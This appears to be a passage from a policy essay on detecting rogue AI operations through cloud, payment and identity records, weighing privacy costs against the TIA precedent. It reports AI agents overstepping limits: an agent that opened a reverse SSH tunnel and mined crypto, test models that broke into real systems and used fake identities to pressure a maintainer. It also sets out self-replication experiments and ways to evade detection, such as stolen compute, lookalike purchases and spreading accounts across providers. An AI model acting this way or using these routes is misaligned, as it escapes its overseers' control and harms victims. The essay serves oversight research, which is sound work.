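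Reporting to the government would be much narrower than record-keeping. A provider would have to file a report when it knew that a transaction with a foreign person could result in training a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" would include awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not avoid the duty by refusing to look. But a rogue operation that ran an existing model instead of training one could rent a hundred H100s for a year without triggering a report.

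The rule appears to have stalled. AGORA still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. On 19 July 2026, it was not among Commerce's entries in *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, 2026), the White House's list of rules under review. Agencies normally submit significant rules for that review before issuing them, so a final version did not look close.

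Part of the legal basis is also gone. Customer identification rests on Executive Order 13984 of January 2021. A March 2026 presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists that order without mentioning a revocation. The training reports and the checks by foreign resellers rest on Order 14110 of October 2023, which a later order revoked in January 2025, according to the same notice. Commerce could apparently still require cloud companies to identify foreign customers, but it would probably need new authority for the rest.

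Chip export rules now require some identity checks too. A rule that Commerce published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January lets exporters apply, case by case, to sell chips of about the power of Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. The buyer must run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The exporter must list remote users who are based, or whose parent company is based, in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. The buyer's data centre must also control which of its customers can use the chips. The rule mentions inference as well as training, so it goes further than the 2024 proposal in that respect. However, it covers only chips sold under these licences, and a company in China or Macau would hold most of the customer records.

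A second rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Its aim is to stop companies from evading chip restrictions by renting capacity in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. A data centre has to find out who ultimately owns its customers to know whether it needs a licence, so in practice the rule should work as an identity check on large users.

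Both rules are designed to find customers with links to particular countries. Neither would apply to an escaped agent that rented servers through a shell company in Delaware.

### Which record gave the first warning

The closest tests of this view are incidents in which an agent unexpectedly took or bought resources, or one customer hid behind many accounts. They suggest that a single observer can often flag such activity, though seldom from payment records.

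The first involved ROME, an AI agent that developers at Alibaba were training to write software. Their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers early one morning. The violations included attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The developers initially suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder.

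The violations recurred at irregular intervals, so the developers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training logs. The unexplained traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In one case the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that lets an external machine in past the firewall. It had also diverted GPUs to cryptocurrency mining, and it had not been prompted to do either.

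The first warning came from a single record stream, the firewall's alerts. To explain it, the developers matched the alerts by time with a second stream, which they could also already access. They needed no purchase or payment records. The mining did raise costs, according to the paper, but a company that pays for its GPUs by the month might see no change in its bill when an agent uses them for something else. ROME's developers were also watching servers they ran themselves. If a copy of the model had left through the tunnel and rented a machine elsewhere, their firewall could not have detected what it did there.

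Payment did raise the alarm in the second case, but about a day late. DN42 is a hobbyist network whose members practise running the technology behind the internet's backbone. On 9 May 2026 an agent posted on the network's code-hosting site, introduced itself as friendly and asked the administrators to register it so it could index the network. It said it had a deadline because its access key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would expire the following week. The network engineer Lan Tian reproduces the exchange in *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42* (2026).

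InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent used the key to rent five large servers, each with 48 virtual processors, along with load balancers and other services, so it could scan the network at 20 gigabits a second. It then repeatedly reapplied its set-up template, duplicating all of it. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. People who discussed the case estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

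AWS had the relevant information much sooner. Its billing data can lag up to 24 hours behind usage, and its budget alerts rely on that data, but its activity log records the launch of a server within minutes. An alert on large server launches could have reached the operator while the agent was still building.

InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and ran up $14,000 in a day after attackers stole its access keys. That is at least 28,000 times its usual daily spending. AWS could have detected the jump from the agency's own spending history, without anyone else's records, but this agency too learned of it from a card charge. The same check would not work on a rogue operation with a new account, which would have no spending history.

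How much a day's delay matters depends on what the operation is doing. One of the DN42 agent's servers had a 22.5-gigabit-per-second connection, which could in theory transfer the 800 gigabytes of Llama 3.1-405B in under five minutes. Billing data that arrives a day late would be far too late to stop a model from copying itself, but it would still be useful against an operation that has to pay rent every month.

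The evidence on DN42 is weaker than the exact dollar figures make it seem. Logan Kelly, writing on the blog of the vendor Waxell, points out that the story relies on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements. About an hour after announcing that they had stopped the agent, the operator emailed the network's members to report the bill and ask for cryptocurrency donations. One member had already thought the agent's first post sounded like a scam. AWS billing is known to lag whether or not the story is true, but the reported size of the bill depends on these accounts.

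Everyone except the operator got their first warning from the agent's own post on a hobbyists' forum, about a day before the charge. Members guessed within hours that the agent would try to scan the network, and some were uneasy. They couldn't see the servers, and AWS had no particular reason to read the forum. But the post named AWS and gave a username, which is roughly what an investigator would need to start a query on suspicion.

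The third case, the harvesting of Claude's answers, is much larger. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts may have looked unremarkable individually. The figures come from Anthropic, which used them partly to argue for export controls on chips. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's claims as allegations.

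Anthropic doesn't say what first raised suspicion, but it was probably the prompts, whose volume, structure and focus differed from normal use. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give well-reasoned insights. That is harmless by itself, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts are much harder to explain innocently. Anthropic then attributed the accounts to particular companies using IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure.

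Payment details mattered less than Didit's quotation from Anthropic suggests. The quoted remark about shared payment methods applies only to DeepSeek, whose campaign involved about 150,000 exchanges, or less than 1% of the total. For Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges, Anthropic relied on request details that matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax's 13 million, it used request details and infrastructure, and checked the timing against the company's published product plans. The other two companies may also have shared payment methods between accounts, but Anthropic doesn't mention it.

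If Anthropic's account is right, the company combined its own records quickly enough to detect MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Someone who favours a single observer could accept that several weak signs together are stronger evidence than one, and still see no need for the company to share its records.

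### What a provider cannot see at its rivals

Anthropic's account also supports the main objection to relying on one company, because some of the resellers' traffic ran through other companies' clouds. Moonshot used several types of account and several routes to the model, which made its campaign harder to recognise as one operation. In some cases, Anthropic identified those responsible with help from industry partners that had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

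Spreading accounts across providers quickly reduces the links each provider can find. Suppose a rogue operation pays for twelve accounts with one card. If all twelve are with one provider, that provider can link 66 pairs of accounts. If the operation spreads them evenly over four providers, each can link only 3 pairs, or 12 in total, and the other 54 pairs are split between providers. With one account at each of twelve providers, no provider can link any of them.

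The card network could link all twelve accounts in every version of the example, because it sees the same card each time. It is therefore also a candidate for the single point to watch, at least for operations that pay by card. But, like a bank, it could not tell what the accounts were doing. The model providers could, but they would not know that the accounts belonged together.

The value of combining records depends heavily on whether a rogue operation would spread its accounts across providers. If it kept one account with one model provider, that provider would have most of the useful evidence, and other providers' records would add little. An early operation might well do this to save work. An operation that had already lost an account to a ban would have good reason to open its next few with other providers.

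Providers can pass each other warnings without pooling all their records. Anthropic reports that it now shares technical indicators of these campaigns with other AI companies, cloud companies and the authorities. However, one expert whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed considered voluntary sharing of AI safety data "deeply unlikely" without regulation. Both can be true because the incentive to share depends on the threat. Anthropic loses money if competitors succeed in copying Claude's answers, but a provider earns revenue from a rogue agent that pays its bills, so it has much less reason to look for one.

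## The case that there would be no telling purchases

Joining records and watching a single company both depend on a rogue operation making distinctive purchases. Sceptics doubt that it would, for two reasons. A capable AI might buy very little because it could steal computing power or use machines that someone already owns. Its purchases might also look just like those of a small AI company, or of a person acting as a front for the AI. There are reasonable answers to the argument about theft, but fewer to the one about lookalike purchases.

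### Taking compute instead of buying it

METR's "rogue replication" threat model, published in November 2024, describes how a population of rogue AI agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown might grow. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models can act on their own, saw no decisive barrier to this growth and thought hidden clusters of machines would be hard to shut down. A hidden cluster would also be hard to find from purchases, because once someone has paid for the hardware, the regular bills are for little more than electricity and an internet connection.

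METR was mostly thinking about future models. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that until recently, frontier models could not complete every step of copying themselves to new machines.

By March 2026, Ee and colleagues at IAPS thought stealing compute was as viable as buying it, and possibly more attractive. Theft suits an agent already good at hacking, and it requires no seller or crypto exchange. It also leaves no payments on a public ledger, where police have become better at tracing them. They thought using stolen logins for cloud accounts was particularly feasible. They also worried about universities and national laboratories, which have plenty of compute and often weaker security than commercial providers. They found networks of hijacked gaming PCs less promising, because the machines vary so much and would be slow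 to work together.

There is a lot of hardware to steal from. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) estimates that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years. The estimate is based on about $472 billion of revenue and prices of $25,000 to $40,000 per GPU, but those figures give about 12 to 19 million. The model used in the paper's experiments fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Most of the GPUs shipped are probably out of an intruder's reach, but if one in 10,000 were open to theft, that would be at least 1,200, more than the largest set-up Ee and colleagues had in mind.

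An AI that already works inside an AI company might not need to break in anywhere. METR studied in 2026 whether agents could start "rogue deployments" inside such companies, and 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* gives a mundane reason an agent might do so. Training rewards models for solving problems aggressively, by whatever means they can find, and more compute often helps. Alibaba's ROME agent had already diverted its developers' GPUs to cryptocurrency mining. An AI company pays for its machines anyway, so no outside seller would have a new purchase to record.

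### What tests have measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks some of the necessary skills with RepliBench, a benchmark first published in April 2025. Its 20 families of tasks cover obtaining resources, copying model weights out of a secure system, installing a model on new machines and keeping it there. The tasks include passing the identity checks needed for financial services and buying compute from a cloud provider. In the original results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of success within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. Many of the agents could navigate cloud providers' sites, but they struggled with identity checks.

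AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reported that the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the evaluations, whereas two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The 60% covers all 11 evaluations together, so it is not a pass rate for identity checks. Models did best at obtaining money and compute, and worst at copying themselves onto the compute and keeping their access to it. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the steps in sequence undetected.

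These results slightly weaken the theft argument, because an agent that can buy easily has less reason to steal. They support the lookalike argument, because an agent that passes an identity check appears in the seller's records as an ordinary verified customer.

In May 2026 Air and colleagues tested whether AI agents could steal computing power and run a model on it. They set up GPU servers running web applications with deliberate security flaws and told an agent to break into one and copy a working model onto it. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. Leaving out runs in which the model refused, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%), while Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 2 of 36. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33%. These models could not copy their own weights, which stay with their developers, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model.

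Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model that runs on a single A100 (an older Nvidia data-centre GPU), copied itself in 33% of runs. In a separate demonstration, researchers started it once on a server in Canada. It broke into servers in the United States, Finland and India in turn, with each new copy attacking the next server. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the model did not pay for any of the machines.

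The servers were easy targets, each with one simple flaw and no defences. The researchers also gave the agent its target's address, so they did not test the step they think is probably the main obstacle, finding vulnerable GPU servers on the open internet. Real companies are better defended, but incidents later that summer showed that some AI models could get past their defences.

### Access that nobody paid for

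In March 2026, outside attackers stole an API key that let METR's software use a developer's public models. They took it from a researcher's server that had become publicly accessible by mistake. Over three weeks they used about $600,000 worth of credits, according to METR (2026), or roughly $28,600 a day. At the prices given earlier, that daily amount would pay for about 380 very active agents or the rent on 476 H100s.

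METR gives three reasons why it did not notice sooner:

- Its staff regularly run huge evaluations and were used to seeing odd error messages, many of them spurious.
- The internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests that the provider had turned away for exceeding usage limits.
- The model developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill and no natural ceiling on spending, and at the time METR could not set a limit on the key.

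Nobody paid for this usage, so even complete, combined bank, card and crypto records would have contained no sign of it. METR discovered the theft when it realised that the extra usage was not part of an evaluation. The attackers were people, as far as anyone knows, and METR does not say what they used the models for. The case is good evidence that stolen access on this scale can last for weeks, but weaker evidence that an AI could obtain it.

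AI models have also gained access to outside systems themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems during tests. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

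One of them, Claude Mythos 5, needed an email account to publish a malicious software package. Registering one required a phone number, which cost money. The model tried to use credentials for payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email service and published the package, which 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies checking new packages. One leaked a credential, which the model used to enter that company's database.

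This was one model on one task, but it suggests that an agent without money may switch to a free alternative rather than give up. The free route was slow. The model committed to its plan after about 70 of the session's 1,881 actions and published the package after about 1,400. Email and phone requirements caused much of the delay. None of the four incidents was a rogue operation. Anthropic found that the models kept to their assigned exercises and did not try to hide what they had done.

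AISI had a similar incident in July. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, this time deliberately giving them internet access. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs, and AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, which a human reviewer refused. One agent also left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. An operation that passes on accounts this way needs fewer new ones, so sellers have fewer sign-ups to examine.

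### Purchases that look like a small company's

An operation that paid for everything might still be hard to recognise. Air and colleagues put the rent for the single A100 needed to run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour, which is $720 to $1,440 over thirty days. Even with a few domains and some API credits added, that would be ordinary monthly spending for a small AI start-up. It would be just as ordinary for a freelance developer, so the purchases would also look natural on the card of a person paying on the AI's behalf.

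Combining the records helps only if some detail doesn't fit. The contradiction test in the earlier worked example was useful only because rogue accounts failed it far more often than AI companies did. A front that really was a small AI company might have no contradictions in its records, so the test would not help find it.

An AI's income need not look suspicious either. Ee and colleagues describe Truth Terminal, an experimental AI with a large online following. It received a $50,000 donation from the investor Marc Andreessen and became a millionaire on paper after a stranger created a crypto token and sent it a share. Truth Terminal was performance art with a human creator, but the money came from people who knew they were giving it to an AI.

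Several security practitioners interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues had related doubts. The software engineer who called it "futile" to look for technical differences explained that agents and people increasingly use the same devices, interfaces and access channels. An agent on someone's laptop uses that person's hardware, browser and network connection, so its traces look like theirs. The security engineer's doubts about automatic detection, mentioned earlier, apply here too. Another practitioner pointed out that company security teams don't record whether an attack involved AI, because it makes no difference to stopping the attack, so nobody has collected the examples a detector would need to learn from.

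These doubts come from experience with servers and networks, and may apply only partly to purchases. A bank or cloud company has a customer's verified name and payment history, which someone studying network traffic usually lacks. One interviewee, a machine learning engineer, was more hopeful and suggested that agents might consistently prefer certain domain names or cloud providers, which purchase records would show. Bollinger and colleagues rate this kind of fingerprinting as medium in both feasibility and value. But another interviewee thought that agents were increasingly building custom infrastructure for each deployment, in which case two rogue operations might have no pattern in common.

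Using a human front also carries risks for the operation. Ee and colleagues note that people hired to set up hardware might become suspicious, steal from the AI or lead the police to it. But the operation would then be discovered through a tip-off or an arrest, and no one would have a reason to look at the purchases until afterwards.

### Victims, cut-offs and growth

Victims of theft often receive a bill for the stolen usage. In February 2026 someone used a stolen key for Google's Gemini models to run up about $82,000 in two days on the account of three developers in Mexico, who normally spent $180 a month. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that Google had not offered to reduce the charge. A small company can hardly overlook a bill 455 times its usual size. Even at METR, which had no bill, usage had increased enough for staff to recognise it eventually.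 A hacked server also leaves traces. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU activity and new model-serving software, though they add that all of these are routine at companies that work with AI.

This is a good answer to the theft argument, but it barely supports combining records, because the victim or its provider can usually detect the theft from its own bills and logs. Other companies' records become useful afterwards, when an investigator wants to know who used the stolen access. The answer is also weaker when an agent takes a small share of a large organisation's compute, because the victim may not notice the increase. It doesn't apply to lookalike purchases, which have no victim to complain.

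Combined records could be more useful if an operation stole money and then bought its compute openly. The victim would report the loss, the bank or public ledger would show where the money went, and a cloud company would have the account that the money paid for. The victim's report would also give investigators a reason to ask for the other records.

Another answer to the theft argument is that stolen access doesn't last, but the evidence for this is mixed. The software repository removed Mythos 5's package within an hour. AISI shut down its test runs within an hour of a security alert, which an agent had triggered by using the Tor network, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier. METR's thieves had access for three weeks. Anthropic did not find its January incident until August, although it had the transcript throughout, and its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts,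 missed it. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion. Each copy in their experiments took 30 to 60 minutes, so ten days would be enough to make at least 240 copies one after another, if there were that many vulnerable servers.

Frequent cut-offs could still end an operation over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stolen access lasts ten days on average, so the operation needs about 36 thefts a year. If each theft has a 10% chance of exposing the whole operation, the operation has a 2% chance of surviving the year. If the risk per theft is 1%, the chance of survival is about 70%. The outcome therefore depends mostly on how well investigators can connect one theft to the next, and much less on how quickly each victim changes its passwords.

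Growth might also force an operation to start buying. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a study of AI agents designed to support themselves, describes an agent that saves its earnings until it can afford to copy itself, then rents another machine for the copy. The agent would depend on sellers that accept cryptocurrency, since it has no legal identity and can't open a bank account. This path is plausible for an agent that earns its money, but one that steals may be able to put off buying for a long time. METR's attackers got the equivalent of hundreds of GPUs from a single key. Growth by theft becomes difficult mainly when the operation needs that much compute permanently, because it must keep finding new victims, any of whom may investigate.

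Once an operation has grown enough that it has to make purchases, the theft argument is much weaker, but the lookalike argument still applies. It is somewhat weaker for large operations, because far fewer start-ups spend $180,000 a month on GPUs than $1,000, and one that does will normally have employees, investors or paying customers whom a cloud company can ask about. An operation that needed only one or two GPUs would never attract that much attention.

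## The case against building such a system

Opponents of joining everyone's purchase records argue that the benefit is too uncertain to justify a certain loss of privacy, which would fall almost entirely on people who have done nothing wrong. They don't have to show that the system would never work, because it might miss most rogue operations, as the sceptics expect, and still harm the people whose records it held.

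### What a joined store would hold

Card payments can reveal a person's doctor, church and political causes. Domain registrations can reveal a product before its launch, and cloud records show roughly how big a company's systems are and when its staff log in. Journalists and dissidents buy proxy services to protect themselves. Each seller already sees part of this information, but a combined database would link all of it to the customer's name.

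Almost everyone whose records the system held would be innocent. In the earlier worked example, the rule that used two flags and a contradiction picked out only about 240 lawful accounts, but the software had to search all 9,999,990 lawful accounts to find them. Harper (2007), testifying to the US Senate about searches for terrorists, objected both to the volume of data on Americans' purchases and lifestyles and to investigating people for entirely lawful behaviour.

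The combined database would also attract thieves. Jonas and Harper (2006) point out in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* that large collections of data are valuable enough to tempt insiders as well as outsiders. This one would contain the card numbers, email addresses and verified names that link people's accounts. It would be especially useful to a rogue operation, which could steal an identity from it to pass a cloud company's checks.

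The system would probably come to be used for other purposes too. *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists*, a 2008 report from the US National Research Council, warned of "mission creep", such as using a system designed to screen for terrorists to catch ordinary criminals. The temptation might be greater with a system for detecting rogue AI, because staff with no confirmed cases to justify their budget could easily find tax evaders, sanctions breakers or unlicensed traders in the same records.

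### Total Information Awareness

The closest precedent is Total Information Awareness (TIA), a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In January 2002, four months after the September 11 attacks, DARPA created the office that ran it. The office's director was John Poindexter, a retired admiral whose conviction for lying to Congress over the Iran-Contra affair had been overturned on appeal.

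Poindexter (2002), in *Overview of the Information Awareness Office*, argued that people planning an attack "must engage in transactions" and would leave signatures in the records. Searching for a rogue AI's purchases relies on a similar theory. Poindexter compared finding these signatures to finding submarines in a noisy ocean. One of the office's projects, Genisys, aimed to let analysts treat databases around the world as if they were one.

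The list of transactions in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2002) included passports, visas, work permits, driving licences, credit cards, airline tickets, car rentals, and purchases of guns and chemicals. Analysts would connect these with events such as arrests. A reporter asked Pete Aldridge, the under secretary responsible, whether bank transactions, doctor's visits and prescriptions would be included too. "Hypothetically they would," Aldridge answered, adding that privacy law would protect personal details. He did not yet know whether the method would need a huge amount of data.

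DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003) explained how a search would work. A "red team" of experienced analysts would imagine possible attacks, work out the preparations each would require, and list the transactions those preparations would involve. Other analysts would search databases for these patterns and develop competing explanations of what they found. DARPA wanted patterns that covered at least 90% of known past attacks by foreign terrorists, and stressed that analysts would not be looking for merely unusual behaviour.

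DARPA tested the transaction searches on synthetic data. A simulation would generate billions of ordinary transactions, and a red team would hide a fake plot among them. In May 2003 these tests had just begun and had no results. Other TIA tools, which filtered real foreign intelligence, had impressed the Pentagon, but the details were classified. DARPA also acknowledged a basic problem, that success is hard to measure because nobody can be sure a plot exists until afterwards.

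By then Congress had already intervened. Early in 2003 it passed a measure by Senator Ron Wyden. According to the ACLU (2003), a civil-liberties group, the measure barred the use of TIA against Americans and made further work conditional on a report within 90 days. DARPA renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness, saying the old name had given some people the impression that the system was for compiling dossiers on citizens. Congress still cut off the programme's funding in September 2003, as the Congressional Research Service's *Data Mining and Homeland Security* recounts.

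The ban exempted counterterrorism tools described in a classified annex, provided that agencies used them only in military operations abroad or in foreign intelligence work wholly overseas or wholly against non-citizens. Much of the research moved to a group that built technology mainly for the National Security Agency (NSA), according to press reports cited by the National Research Council. *NSA Warrantless Wiretapping and Total Information Awareness* (Schneier, 2006) identifies two of the transferred parts as the core system for integrating the tools, which became "Basketball", and software to help analysts anticipate attacks, which became "Topsail".

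DARPA had planned to spend $13.8 million over three years on privacy technology, including audit trails that nobody could alter. After the move, the NSA's research group dropped the privacy project and the audit trails, according to *“TIA,” NSA* (2006), an article on Military.com. The ACLU (March 2008) quoted a press report in which current and former officials described the NSA searching huge volumes of bank transfers, card transactions and travel records for suspicious patterns. It is unclear how much of that system came from TIA.

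Congress ended DARPA's Total Information Awareness programme before it had any results, so it cannot settle whether pattern searches work, but it is better evidence about safeguards. The National Research Council's committee concluded that the immediate effect of Congress's decision was to push this work out of public view and stop the privacy research. Supporters of combining records could reasonably take that as a reason to build such a system openly, with controls from the start. Opponents could reply that the controls were dropped first once the programme was out of public view.

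### Too few cases to learn from

Jeff Jonas was an engineer at IBM who specialised in linking records, and Jim Harper worked on information policy at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They favoured following links outward from a known suspect and did not oppose combining records as such, but they thought that searching everyone's records for a statistical pattern would fail against terrorism.

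Their main example was the September 11 attacks. By late August 2001 the FBI was looking for two of the future hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, but it had assigned the search to one agent who had no experience with counterterrorism leads and had given him 30 days to start. Both men had opened bank accounts and obtained driving licences in their real names, and al-Hazmi was in the San Diego telephone directory. Other hijackers shared addresses, telephone numbers, a frequent-flyer number and credit cards, so an investigator who found one could have found more. These shared details were very useful as join keys, but only to an investigator who already had a suspect's name.

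A system for detecting rogue AI operations would have to start without a known pattern to search for. Companies that predict what customers will buy can learn from millions of past purchases, and card-fraud models learn from thousands of known frauds a year. Even with that much data, Jonas and Harper note, over 90% of the people whom marketers select don't buy anything. Major terrorist attacks happened once or twice every few years, and each was different, so they offered little to learn from. Searching for anything unusual instead would be no better, since terrorists could avoid detection by behaving normally.

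A test that wrongly flags 1% of innocent people would flag 3 million if applied to 300 million Americans, or about 158,000 for each of the 19 September 11 hijackers. The 1% is an assumption, though, and the result depends heavily on it. A test that wrongly flagged one person in a million would produce only 300 false leads.

Jonas and Harper also describe a real search by Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint. Soon after the attacks, he looked for people with characteristics he associated with terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. His final list of 1,200 people contained five of the hijackers. Jonas and Harper call this a failure because more than 99% of the names were wrong. That seems a little harsh, since one in 240 is about 66,000 times better than picking Americans at random. Their stronger objection is that Asher made the list when he already knew who the hijackers were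 and how they had operated, so it is weak evidence of what he could have found before the attacks. The search also put people under suspicion for being Muslim.

The National Research Council reached a similar but more qualified conclusion two years later. Its committee judged that identifying terrorists automatically by searching for anomalies was neither feasible nor desirable, because most anomalies would be innocent and the false leads would exhaust investigators. It saw some value in searching for patterns that analysts had good reason to link to an attack. But it said investigators should treat a match only as a lead, and that nobody should be arrested, searched or denied a right because of a match alone.

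The committee also worried about false matches between files and found that nobody seemed to measure systematically how often they happened. It recommended developing searches on synthetic data, then trying them at a few sites before wider use. It knew of no counterterrorism data-mining programme that had been evaluated this way.

### How far the terrorism argument carries over

There are even fewer past cases of rogue AI than of terrorism, and no self-sustaining operation has been confirmed. Nobody can train a model on the purchases of known rogue operations, so the argument against learned patterns applies in full. Developers could run a search on a sample of ordinary accounts to measure how often it flags lawful customers, but they could not measure what share of rogue operations it would find. If a search produced no hits, there might be no rogue operations, or the search might be using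 the wrong criteria.

The argument is weaker against searches for patterns based on what an operation needs. The National Research Council's committee thought such a search might be reasonable if attackers had few options, even without a historical example. An AI has fewer options than a terrorist group in one respect, because it cannot run without compute. But it can steal compute, and thousands of lawful companies buy the same kind of machines, so knowing what an operation needs narrows the search but is not enough to identify anyone.

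Researchers can also produce examples in a way that was impossible with terrorism, by giving an AI agent money in a controlled setting, telling it to keep itself running and recording what it buys. That would be more informative than asking a red team to imagine a plot. The results might still depend heavily on the model and the instructions, and an agent told to survive may not buy the same things as one that has escaped. By the committee's reasoning, detecting simulated cases would not prove that the system can detect real ones.

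False leads might also do less damage than they do in terrorism investigations. The committee noted that a bank can usually clear up a mistaken fraud alert by contacting the customer, whereas a terrorism lead may bring surveillance. A cloud company could likewise start by asking who runs an account. Suspending the servers first would do much more harm, since a small firm might lose its customers within days.

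The committee considered assessing what people are capable of, for example from suspicious purchases, less intrusive than inferring their intentions from what they read and whom they know. Looking for a hundred rented H100s is mostly a way of assessing capability. Finding out whether a responsible person controls them is more intrusive, because an investigator has to examine the customer's identity and activities.

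### Federal records since 2025

The worry about widening purposes became more concrete on 20 March 2025, when US President Trump signed an executive order called *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. It told agencies to give designated federal officials full access to unclassified records and to remove rules that hindered sharing between agencies. It also sought "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money, including data in outside companies' databases.

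On the same day, Ellen Hollander, a federal judge in Maryland, temporarily barred the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team, from personal data at the Social Security Administration. She called its search for fraud a "fishing expedition", a phrase a reporter had used about TIA in 2002. In June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed the team access while the case continued.

The government soon used federal records for immigration enforcement too, though not all of this sharing relied on the March order. Immigration officials asked the tax authority for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. One federal judge declined to block the arrangement in May 2025, and another halted it that November. In August 2025 a judge in California stopped immigration officials from using Medicaid health-insurance data from 20 states, then in December let them use some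 basic details, such as addresses.

These disputes concern records that the government already held, and the order does not by itself give it access to the customer files of banks or cloud companies. But they are good evidence that people who hand over data for one purpose cannot count on a later administration to keep to that purpose. Anyone designing a database of purchase records would have to assume that future officials might want to use it for something else.

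### Narrower searches and limits on use

Jonas and Harper's alternative, a query on suspicion, would address much of this objection. The records would stay with the companies that made them, and in the earlier example an investigator would ask about 100 accounts instead of searching 10 million. There would be no central store to steal, and officials would find it harder to secretly use the system for another purpose.

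A query about one suspect can expand to thousands of other accounts. Suppose each account shares a detail with 20 new ones. Following those links one step from the suspect brings in 20 accounts, two steps another 400, and three steps another 8,000. A reseller's payment card could link thousands of accounts in a single step. A rule would therefore need to limit the number of steps and require a new reason for going further.

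The larger drawback of relying on queries is that they require a first sign of trouble. They would miss an operation that spread its accounts so thinly that no company suspected any of them. Bulk joining would also miss it if the combined records contained no contradiction, so giving up bulk joining probably loses fewer cases than it first appears.

Limits on use and retention could make either method safer. The National Research Council suggested letting officials use data against terrorism but not in ordinary criminal cases. It conceded that people who distrust the government would prefer a limit on collection, which would be harder for officials to break than a limit on use. The TIA exception and the disputes since 2025 both support that preference. Deleting records early gives firmer protection because deleted records can't be misused, but it would also erase evidence of the early purchases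 of an operation that grew slowly. Logs of who searched the data can be kept after the data is deleted, so auditors could still trace an abuse years later.

Taipale (2007) was more optimistic about technical controls. In Senate testimony that partly answered Jonas and Harper, he argued that tamper-proof audit records and access controls, together with suitable policies, would let familiar forms of oversight keep working.

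### Matching lists without exchanging them

Cryptography offers a way to compare two lists without either side handing its list over. The method is called *private set intersection*. Suppose a bank and a cloud company want to know which email addresses appear on both of their lists of suspicious customers. One common version works like this:

1. Both companies turn each address into a number, using the same public formula.
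2. Each company scrambles its own numbers with a secret key and sends them to the other.
3. Each scrambles the numbers it has received with its own key. The order of scrambling makes no difference, so an address on both lists ends up as the same number.
4. The companies compare the doubly scrambled lists. Equal numbers are matches, and the rest look random.

Each company scrambles a number by raising it to a secret power and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime. In a small example, the prime is 23, the address is converted to the number 4, the bank's key is 3 and the cloud company's is 7. The bank computes 4³ = 64, which leaves 18, and the cloud company then computes 18⁷, which leaves 6. If the cloud company goes first, 4⁷ leaves 8, and the bank's 8³ also leaves 6. With numbers hundreds of digits long, neither company can feasibly undo the other's scrambling.

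The method finds only exact matches, so changed email addresses and differing payment tokens defeat it. A dishonest participant could also enter every possible telephone number and learn the other side's whole list, unless the rules cap the size of the lists and someone checks where the entries came from. Even when both sides are honest, the bank learns from a match that the cloud company suspects the customer.

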